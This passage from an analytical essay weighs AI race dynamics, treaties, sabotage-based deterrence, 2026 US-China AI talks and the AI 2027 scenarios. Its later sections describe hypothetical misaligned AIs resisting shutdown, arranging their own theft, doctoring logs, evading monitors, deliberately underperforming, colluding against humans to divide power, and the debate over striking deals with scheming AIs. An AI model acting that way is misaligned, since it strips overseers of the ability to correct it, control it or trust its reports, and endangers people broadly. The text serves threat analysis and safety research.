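| Enmity 1 | 50% | 83% |

With a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader can choose a safety level of up to one third without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose one half, the follower could win with a level of just under 0.33, which is better for the follower than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

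A theft can both shorten the lead and provoke retaliation that makes the two countries more hostile. According to the table, if enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 while the lead shrank from six months to two, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 83%.

American competitors reduce the effect of a theft, because only the closest rival matters here. Suppose enmity is 1 everywhere and an American company is three months behind. The theft then raises the chance of disaster only from 75% to 83%. If the company is one month behind, the chance is 92% with or without a theft.

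But an American company might mind an OpenBrain victory much less than China would. If we extend the model to give each follower its own enmity, the leader's safety can't exceed the lowest Δ/*e* among them. An American company three months behind with an enmity of 0.25 doesn't limit OpenBrain's safety, since 0.25/0.25 = 1. DeepCent, with an enmity of 1, then sets the limit both before and after the theft, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 83%. How much a theft matters therefore depends on whether OpenBrain's American competitors are nearly as desperate to win as China is.

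### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, which means the teams' abilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
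|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A larger µ makes it safer, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes chances when it is weak, so a risky winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes chances if another team is close behind.

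More openness can also make the race safer. If cutting corners matters a great deal and the teams are fairly friendly, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.25, the risk is 42% with public information and 73% with private. Outside the model, countries can also be wrong about each other. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, when the United States was ahead. A leading country that wrongly believes its rival is close might slow down if it learned the truth.

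A long lead can be dangerous too. In the two-team case above, the more capable team always wins, so the follower never carries out its threat to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies races between states in which a follower that is far behind may have reason to gamble. Suppose luck plays a part, and the follower has a 5% chance of winning with a 90% safe AI or a 30% chance with a 40% safe one. If it minds losing as much as a disaster, the gamble raises its payoff from 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the leader's AI is 90% safe, the gamble also raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 25%. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower would do slightly better with the safer AI, even though the leader would then be more likely to win.

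A theft might make the laggard less reckless by giving it a better chance of winning. AI 2027 shows little sign of this. In its slowdown ending, DeepCent is level with OpenBrain in December 2027, but a month later it still picks a quick alignment method because it can't risk slowing down.

The theft of Agent-2 fits some of the assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* well. OpenBrain knows which model China took, and China knows how good it is, so the situation right after the theft is close to the paper's public-information case. Safety work also slows development in the scenario, and the first superintelligence is worth a great deal to whoever controls it. But the paper's model assumes that the teams' capabilities are fixed and independent, while a theft makes DeepCent's capability depend on OpenBrain's, and the stolen copy soon goes out of date. The model's teams also can't sabotage each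 other or sign treaties.

Perhaps more importantly, the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while OpenBrain's committee argues about whether there is any. If most members think Agent-4 is probably fine, they aren't deliberately trading safety for speed, and a longer lead would help only if they used it to find out more about the risk. So the model gives a good reason to expect a closer rival to make a leader less careful, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

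### Would closer parity help to get a treaty?

A theft might still be worth its risks if it persuaded the leading country to negotiate. In AI 2027, the two governments fail to agree at four points when the gap between them is fairly small:

| Date | Ending | DeepCent's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Both | Two months behind | China's overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere |
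| November 2027 | Race | Three months behind | The President turns down a pause, despite unprecedented Chinese concessions |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | Similar AI, but a fifth of OpenBrain's compute | Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, and nothing happens |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Slightly behind | The President chooses to race instead of making a deal |

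The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* help explain why China is usually keener on a deal. At an enmity of 1, racing is worth a country's chance of winning multiplied by the chance that the winner's AI is safe. Suppose both governments put the chance of safety at 90% and value a deal at 0.6. A leader who is 90% sure of winning gets 0.81 from racing and refuses the deal, while its rival gets only 0.09 and strongly prefers the deal. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.45 to both, so both should prefer the deal.

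On this reasoning, parity should make a deal more likely. But the leader would also prefer the deal if it thought the winner's AI had only a 60% chance of being safe, because racing would then be worth 0.54 even to a country 90% sure of winning. Good evidence of misalignment could therefore make the leader prefer a deal without a theft, just as a closer rival could.

The United States and China have AIs of similar ability in December 2027 and still don't agree, but this is a weak test of parity because neither expects it to last. OpenBrain has five times as much compute and can expect to pull ahead. China fears this enough to consider war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Parity can bring a leader to negotiate only if it looks likely to last, and stolen weights give only a few months of near parity before the thief starts to fall behind for lack of chips.

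Parity can also make an agreement harder to keep. A month of secret research could put a country ahead if the two are level, but not if it is six months behind. At parity, each country would therefore have more to gain by cheating, and both would want stricter inspections. In the scenario, neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the available technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty. A recent theft gives the Americans another reason to doubt China.

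In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety are more optimistic about inspections. They argue that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, rather than relying on the futuristic technology that sceptics think a cheat-proof slowdown would require. They also report that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

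Auditors could inspect a company's computers and records under supervision, without taking the weights away. But giving a rival's inspectors comprehensive access would still create new opportunities for spies. A government that had just lost a frontier model to an insider would probably find that risk hard to accept. In both endings, the two countries eventually make a deal, but by then superintelligent AIs are arranging it.

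### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Since every country knows this, none has much to gain by trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI 2027* cites the report in a note for the idea that the logic of nuclear deterrence partly applies to advanced AI.

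The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to bombing datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to make clear to each other how they would respond to particular acts, and to build datacentres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They combine deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also want their own country to stay competitive, for instance by making more chips at home.

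Buterin seeks balance by spreading defensive technology widely, while they want a few great powers to hold each other back and everyone else to go without the most dangerous models. A theft of weights works against their plan, because someone could leak or steal each new copy too. It also makes sabotage less useful. America could slow DeepCent down by bombing the chips that run Agent-2, but it couldn't take the model away, because a copy takes up only a few terabytes and China could keep spares anywhere.

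Spying also supports deterrence, since a country can't threaten to stop a project it doesn't know about. But an insider who can report on a training run may also be able to help steal the resulting model. OpenBrain can't easily tell which he is there to do, and it will try to catch him either way. In the scenario, China loses its last spy in August 2027, just before Agent-4 arrives, so it can't monitor OpenBrain's work when deterrence would most require it.

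Critics have raised several other objections. It isn't clear which step should trigger an attack, because progress in AI is gradual and much of it comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody has to carry out the threat, whereas a country that relies on sabotage has to strike first, perhaps on weak evidence, and hope that its rival doesn't treat the strike as the start of a war. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can protect its datacentres, spread its work over several sites and restart from saved copies.

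Events in the scenario partly support the last objection. Neither China nor OpenBrain is deterred, and America's first cyberattacks achieve little. In the slowdown ending, the attacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028, but DeepCent still builds a superintelligence. Only military strikes might have stopped it, and the United States plans these but never carries them out.

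Defenders of the idea could reply that neither government in the scenario tries deterrence properly. Neither tells the other which step would bring an attack, and China's threats of war are vague. A clear threat might have made OpenBrain's argument, "Why stop when we are winning?", much less attractive. It would also have been dangerous, because the side making the threat might have had to act on it within weeks, while progress was accelerating and both sides were guessing about the other's AI.

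### Talks between the two governments in 2026

By late 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI, though they had agreed on few details. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, he proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

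At their September summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

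The two official statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The United States also promised the next exchange by November, while China promised it in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed to a more serious gap. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other.

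Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also said the United States had tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), described a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

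The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. In the race ending, even a strict version of the agreement would not have helped until 2028, when American commanders take humans out of the loop. Before that, people make all the important decisions, including the decision to keep using Agent-4.

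The incident channel could help more directly. If an AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the attack, and China might hold back. After a theft, the victim could use the channel to demand an explanation and say how it would respond, which might at least keep retaliation from spreading to Taiwan. But a government that had stolen a model would probably deny it, and the published terms don't say whether either side would have to answer.

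## Whether the rival AIs would restrain each other or cooperate against humans

In both endings of AI 2027, the superintelligent AIs that arrange the final deal between the United States and China are also negotiating for themselves. This is a problem for anyone relying on rival AIs to keep each other in check, because a second AI protects people only if it would rather stop the first from taking over than share in the takeover.

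### The pact in the race ending

By early 2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 is winning over Washington and DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman. DeepCent-2 is suspicious of its adversary and recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. An aligned AI in its position could warn people, but DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but humans are in the way of both, so the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans.

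The AIs remain rivals in public. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each government, fearing the other, gives its own AI more factories and more control over weapons. An outside observer might well conclude that the two AIs were serving their own governments and that a balance of power was keeping the peace.

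In 2029 America and China agree to end the arms race and replace both their AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. It actually serves a compromise that the two misaligned AIs reached to avoid fighting each other. Once Consensus-1 is running everywhere, it has no rival.

### How Consensus-1 does without trust

Two parties that distrust each other have trouble disarming, because whoever disarms first is vulnerable to the other. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 avoid this problem by designing Consensus-1 and its hardware together. Each country then gradually replaces its old chips with the new ones while checking that the other is keeping pace.

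Suppose each side has 100 datacentres and has converted 30 of them to run Consensus-1 when one side breaks the deal. Its 70 unconverted datacentres would face its own 30 converted ones plus the other side's 100, so it would be outnumbered 130 to 70. After 60 conversions, it would be outnumbered 160 to 40. Cheating becomes less attractive with every step, so neither AI needs to trust the other's intentions. Secret datacentres wouldn't help much, since a country's converted infrastructure would be bound to hunt them down.

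A deal between the rival AIs only works if they can give a superintelligence exactly the goals they agreed on, which nobody can do today. AI 2027 assumes they can by that point in its scenario, reasoning that if you can align an AI with its developer's rules, you can align it with a treaty. Governments could in principle use the same method for a treaty that served people. But in the race ending, only the AIs that designed Consensus-1 understand its goals.

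### A bargain with one aligned AI

DeepCent-2 is just as misaligned in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, but its American counterpart, Safer-4, is aligned with the American oversight committee. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the knowledge of China's leaders, admits in a deniable way that it is misaligned, and asks for an offer. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more.

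Both governments get a peace treaty that gives them nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 enforces the treaty and, secretly, the AIs' own bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. In 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup follows with help from drones.

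In this ending, the American AI does restrain the Chinese one. China's theft of Agent-2 contributed nothing to that. If anything, it helped DeepCent-2 become strong enough to have something to bargain with.

Safer-4 also gets good terms because OpenBrain has five times as much compute. That advantage complicates the gradual replacement. If America has 500 datacentres, China has 100, and both convert the same percentage at each stage, America's unconverted datacentres outnumber all the others combined until 40% are converted. At that point America has 300 unconverted datacentres, which equals its 200 converted ones plus China's 100. Until then, America could break the deal and probably win, if datacentres are a fair measure of strength. It could reassure DeepCent-2 by converting its first 200 before China starts. DeepCent-2 might accept the risk anyway, because waiting would leave it in a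 worse position.

### A theft that the stolen AI wants

In AI 2027, the model that China steals plays no part in the theft. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, an AI arranges its own theft. Its author, who signs as Steven, wrote it in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in choosing the events. The two main changes from AI 2027's assumptions are that OpenBrain's American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important, but keeps AI 2027's dates.

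China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before, and DeepCent trains it further and calls it Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph make their next models more capable by letting them reason in a form that people can't read. Elaris tries this too, but finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch and keeps to readable reasoning for now. Then a NeuroMorph model updating a hospital's software removes a safety check to speed up the program, although it knows this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. With the help of NeuroMorph's research, Elaris eventually builds Elara-3, which is aligned even though people can't read its reasoning.

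In September Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain may discover its misalignment and shut it down. It could copy itself out of the datacentre, but it would then have little compute, no powerful allies, and no alibi if someone caught it. A Chinese theft of its weights would solve all three problems. Chinese hackers often try to steal weights, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence, without even the hackers knowing that it helped them.

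DeepCent's staff leave most of the work of examining Agent-4 to Deep-1, which is itself misaligned. This weakens the best argument for a theft, which was that a second team of people might find what OpenBrain had missed. Deep-1 evades the staff's monitoring, starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them. The two AIs then merge their operations, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through DeepCent's research. Each would betray the other as soon as it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they keep cooperating.

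In America, a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's concerns about Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 too. By then Deep-1 has learned so much from Agent-4 that DeepCent renames it Deep-2, and China has taken the lead from the United States for the first time. Agent-4 has also sent copies of itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

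On 5 November Agent-4 leaks its weights on every platform it can reach and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance and that it can help them catch up. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4, and offers access to Elara-3 and American compute to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, and begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, which makes governments more willing to use it against crime. As international tension rises, some governments let it aim their drones and missiles, and it plants back doors in other governments' military software. It also works with a few terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses.

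Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect it to shrink as Elara-3 uses America's much larger stock of chips to improve. They decide to escalate the crisis. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets the remaining 25% for America and its allies and can act as it likes on Earth.

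A new version of Consensus-1 will enforce both this bargain and a public arms control treaty. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, so the countries begin by switching off about 90% of the world's AI compute and sending inspectors to the rest. The treaty holds, and humanity survives with a quarter of the universe.

### Many hosts for one actor

By late November 2027 in this scenario, more governments have a frontier AI than at any point in AI 2027. Buterin wants power spread among many local actors, and a leaked model reaches far more of them than a stolen one. But a dozen governments running Agent-4 are not a dozen independent powers, because Agent-4 pursues the same plan in all of them, using the compute, weapons and political cover they provide. It can protect its goals from retraining, and it can refuse or deliberately underperform when a host's request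 would interfere with that plan.

Elara-3 restrains it. Elaris, the separate company that built Elara-3, was more careful than OpenBrain about unreadable reasoning and devoted more than twice as large a share of its compute to safety. After the President sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, Elara-3 also has the resources to overtake its rivals.

| Story | AIs that make the bargain | Aligned AI among them | Outcome for people |
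|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | None | Almost everyone dies in 2030 |
| Slowdown ending | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 | They survive, with most of space for America and its allies |
| 2026 scenario | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Elara-3 | They survive, with a quarter of space for America and its allies |

In these stories, no misaligned AI protects people from another misaligned AI. When people survive, they have an aligned AI with a large supply of chips, and neither the AI nor the chips came from a theft.

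The 2026 scenario also suggests that even a weaker misaligned AI can win large concessions. Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have a 10% chance of winning everything, yet they get 75% of space. They can demand this much because Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and they don't. If Elara-3 also put their chance of victory at 10%, then, leaving aside the damage from a war that people won, the deal would be worth accepting only if a quarter of space were at least 90% as good for people as all of it. That may be true, since people would struggle to use even a quarter, but three quarters of space is a lot to give up to avoid a 10% risk.

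Steven argues that an aligned AI can truthfully say it is trustworthy, and can expect human support if people work out which AI is which. A misaligned AI, however, can use whichever attacks are hardest to defend against, without having to ask permission or obey the law. More frontier developers make it more likely that both kinds of AI will exist, and he is unsure which would win.

### How much the scenario can prove

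A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. Kokotajlo, commenting on it for the AI Futures Project, likes the scenario but finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He also concedes a flaw in the slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people shut it down, and says he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if China stole one and gave it to the other to study.

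Steven thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he wrote the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. He is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. If Elara-3 had been misaligned, the three AIs could have made much the same deal and excluded humans.

One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change American policy and guessed that it would take about 10,000. Another, on the AI Futures Project blog, pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while hiding the weapons behind it. The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which America seemed to give up its lead for no obvious reason.

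The theft requires fewer unusual assumptions than the treaty. An AI has to expect that its developer will shut it down, have some control over its own security, and know that someone outside wants to steal it. All three are already true of Agent-4 in AI 2027. These conditions also limit the thief's choice of model, because the AI most willing to help with its own theft is one that has something to fear from its developer.

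### Would one of the AIs side with people?

Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson debated this under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's reply. Finnveden expects that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will be willing and able to coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would conspire with each other rather than with some group of humans. He argued that if just one changed sides, it could inform on all the rest.

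Davidson's point implies that having several rival AIs is of some value even if all of them are misaligned. If five AIs are in a conspiracy and each has an independent 10% chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But this calculation only counts AIs with separate motivations, so a dozen countries running the same leaked model would add just one potential informer. A copy retrained by a thief might be only partly independent of the original, in which case it would raise the chance by less than a fully independent AI would.

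Another commenter, GideonF, gave the example of three AIs that might each get a third of the universe if they took over together, while humanity could offer an informer among them 80% to defeat the other two. If that AI values resources in proportion to their amount and is certain that the conspiracy would succeed, it should accept the offer if it thinks people are at least 42% likely to keep their word (0.42 × 80% is about a third).

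Thane Ruthenis replied that people can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can't enforce it or check that it is sound. The AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to hold it to its promise, it would supply tools with hidden flaws, and even a mathematical proof might exploit an error in the software that checks proofs. This is a strong objection to any deal that hands victory to one misaligned AI. It is weaker if people only want one AI to inform on the others, because they might be able to check its evidence without otherwise trusting it.

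Finnveden mainly doubts that people would credibly promise any AI a large part of all future resources, and points out that this would be a serious loss even if it worked. In GideonF's example, if people offered 1% instead of 80%, an AI that trusted them completely would still prefer to conspire unless it thought the conspiracy had less than a 3% chance of success. Davidson answered that a small offer could be enough if each additional resource is worth less to the AI than the last. Finnveden agreed, and said this was why he had specified resource-hungry AIs. An AI with modest wants might be satisfied with a large amount of bitcoin.

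They also disagreed about whether humans' or AIs' promises would be more credible. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. He argued that AIs planning a takeover can trust each other's promises less because they are lying and breaking the law, and he compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't rely on promises and would instead try to ensure that each kept bargaining power after the takeover. Consensus-1 is roughly this kind of arrangement, and so is the way Agent-4 and Deep-2 make themselves dependent on each other.

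Finnveden puts the chance that people would make large offers below 50%, even if such offers could prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that a few people might be enough, since a payment doesn't require all of humanity to agree. Finnveden answered that a few people can't grant an AI legal rights that later governments are unlikely to cancel, so a substantial deal would probably need a government's backing.

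Nobody in the 2026 scenario uses Davidson's strategy, although there is an obvious opportunity. Elara-3 could have offered Deep-2 60% of space to turn against Agent-4. Deep-2 would have gained ten percentage points, and people would have kept 40% instead of 25%. The offer could have failed, because Agent-4 might have used its weapons in revenge and Deep-2 might have suspected that it would be betrayed next. Still, a three-way bargain isn't obviously stable when any two parties can do better by dropping the third, and people with an aligned AI would be in a good position to exploit that. Without an aligned AI, they would have to outbid and outwit the other AIs on their own, and Finnveden's view seems more convincing in that case.

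### Could the AIs keep a bargain of their own?

The pact in the race ending could also fail because the AIs can't carry it out. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, thinks they would have good reason to cooperate. He gives about a 70% chance that DeepCent's AI, though weaker, has enough leverage to make Agent-5 prefer a contract to a contest, if negotiating took no effort or resources. DeepCent's AI could, for instance, get China to threaten or bomb American datacentres. But he doubts that they could carry out the contract, because the weaker AI, like someone buying a used car from an expert mechanic, couldn't tell whether the jointly designed successor contained a trick.

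He also thinks it would be extremely hard to combine the two AIs' values, which are tangled up with everything else in their networks. He gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. The slowdown ending largely avoids this difficulty, because Consensus-1 only has to enforce a division of territory and can do that without sharing either side's values. But DeepCent-2 would still have to check the work of a more capable designer.

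Gatlen suggests a simpler contract, which he compares to Russian roulette. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead draw lots, with an 80% chance of winning for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent's AI, and delete the loser. This would double each AI's chance of winning, but nobody could force the loser to accept deletion.

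The ability to make binding commitments doesn't guarantee agreement either. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes two AIs that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource. If each commits before it can see what the other has done, both are bound to demands that add up to 120%.

These obstacles should give people little comfort. If the AIs can't agree, they may fight with drones and engineered diseases, which could also kill humans. A failed conspiracy helps people if one side exposes the other while people can still shut both down. But in the race ending, Agent-5 is already close to running the American government by the time the AIs make their pact.

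### Deals with weaker AIs

Later work on bargaining with AIs has focused on models that are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author, looks at AIs that conspire against their developers but have little chance of success. It argues that an AI strong enough to take over would probably turn down a deal, whereas a weaker one may have no better option. Making such deals doesn't require first settling whether AIs have feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it is enough if AIs respond to incentives.

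*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a scheming AI that its developer has withdrawn from use. In return for some resources later, it could review its past work and point out where its copies had secretly sabotaged safety research. People could check that evidence at once, so they wouldn't have to trust the AI much. A promise not to attempt a takeover is worth less, because they would find out only later whether the AI had kept it.

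The AI has reason to be wary too. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs are badly placed to judge whether an offer is genuine, because people control so much of what AIs see and remember. The *Taxonomy* is fairly hopeful that developers can reduce this problem, for instance by choosing deals they can complete soon and verifiably. It is less sure that there will always be terms that suit both sides, and points out that outsiders often lack the authority to give an AI what it wants. A developer could also train its model to refuse other people's offers.

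A fast takeoff leaves little time for any of this. In one example from the *Taxonomy*, a developer at first controls its AI so well that it doesn't need to pay it. After a single jump in capability, the AI is too powerful and ambitious to accept even $100 billion. AI 2027 describes such a jump in the few months between Agent-3 and Agent-4.

Theft makes these deals harder because it gives the AI another option. An AI that faces shutdown and has no way to escape might accept modest terms in return for information about AIs like itself. If a foreign government is trying to steal it, the AI can hope to run elsewhere with plenty of compute and perhaps an ally. In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain could still have offered Agent-4 a deal in October 2027, but it would have been competing with DeepCent without knowing it.

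## Other ways to have several comparable developers, and their costs

In the stories where people survive, the aligned AI that bargains for them comes from a developer that trained it lawfully. A country that wants several comparable AIs therefore doesn't need theft to get them. Several companies can compete near the frontier, an owner can let outsiders use a model that stays on its servers, states can agree to share one, or a developer can publish its weights. The table compares these four routes with a theft like China's.

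| Route | Who gains | Does safety knowledge come too? | Can anyone withdraw it? | Likely reaction of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | One state with good spies and many chips | Only what the weights contain | No | Retaliation and tighter security |
| Several companies near the frontier | The companies, their customers and their government | Some, through publications and staff who change jobs | Only a government, by merging or closing companies | Each company hurries |
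| Access to a hosted model | Customers the owner accepts | The owner keeps its safeguards running | Yes, at any time | They try to distil it |
| Agreed sharing between states | Member states | Yes, if their researchers work together | Yes, unless members hold full copies | Outsiders may start their own project |
| Open release | Anyone with enough chips | Only what the developer publishes | No | Competitors lose sales and governments consider limits |

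### Three months apart

Kokotajlo would be more optimistic about Buterin's defences if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and if at least one of them had an aligned AI.

Judging by the models they sell, the leading companies are close enough today to count as comparable. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind with a score of 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, still gave the two companies the same model score.

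Differences of a point or two on such scales mean little. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Fable 5.1 at 164 on the same index, two points below Mantell and Stewart's figure. Lee also found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. This is encouraging for defence because a company slightly behind overall may still have the best AI for finding bugs.

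But these scores are for released models, and companies may have much better models in-house. Each month of lead will also matter more once AI greatly speeds up research.

### The cost of alignment

Kokotajlo doubts that a company could stay that close and also have an aligned AI, because he expects the necessary safety work to set it back by more than three months. Close competition also leaves less time for this work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race ahead and then use its lead for alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month.

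Suppose a careful company is one month ahead of its nearest rival and stops for four months to make its AI safe. It ends up three months behind, which is the limit of what Kokotajlo would accept. If the work takes six months, the company ends up five months behind. It then has to do its research with a weaker AI than its rivals have, so it may keep falling further behind.

A developer loses less ground by pausing if its competitors pause at the same time. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, wrote in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) that he wants everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the companies that care most about alignment to arrange one among themselves.

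A company could also pause first and see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. This limits the possible loss, since a company with a one-month lead could try it for a month and, at worst, end up level with its nearest rival, having done an extra month of alignment work. Irving warns that a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to get than a pause. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do.

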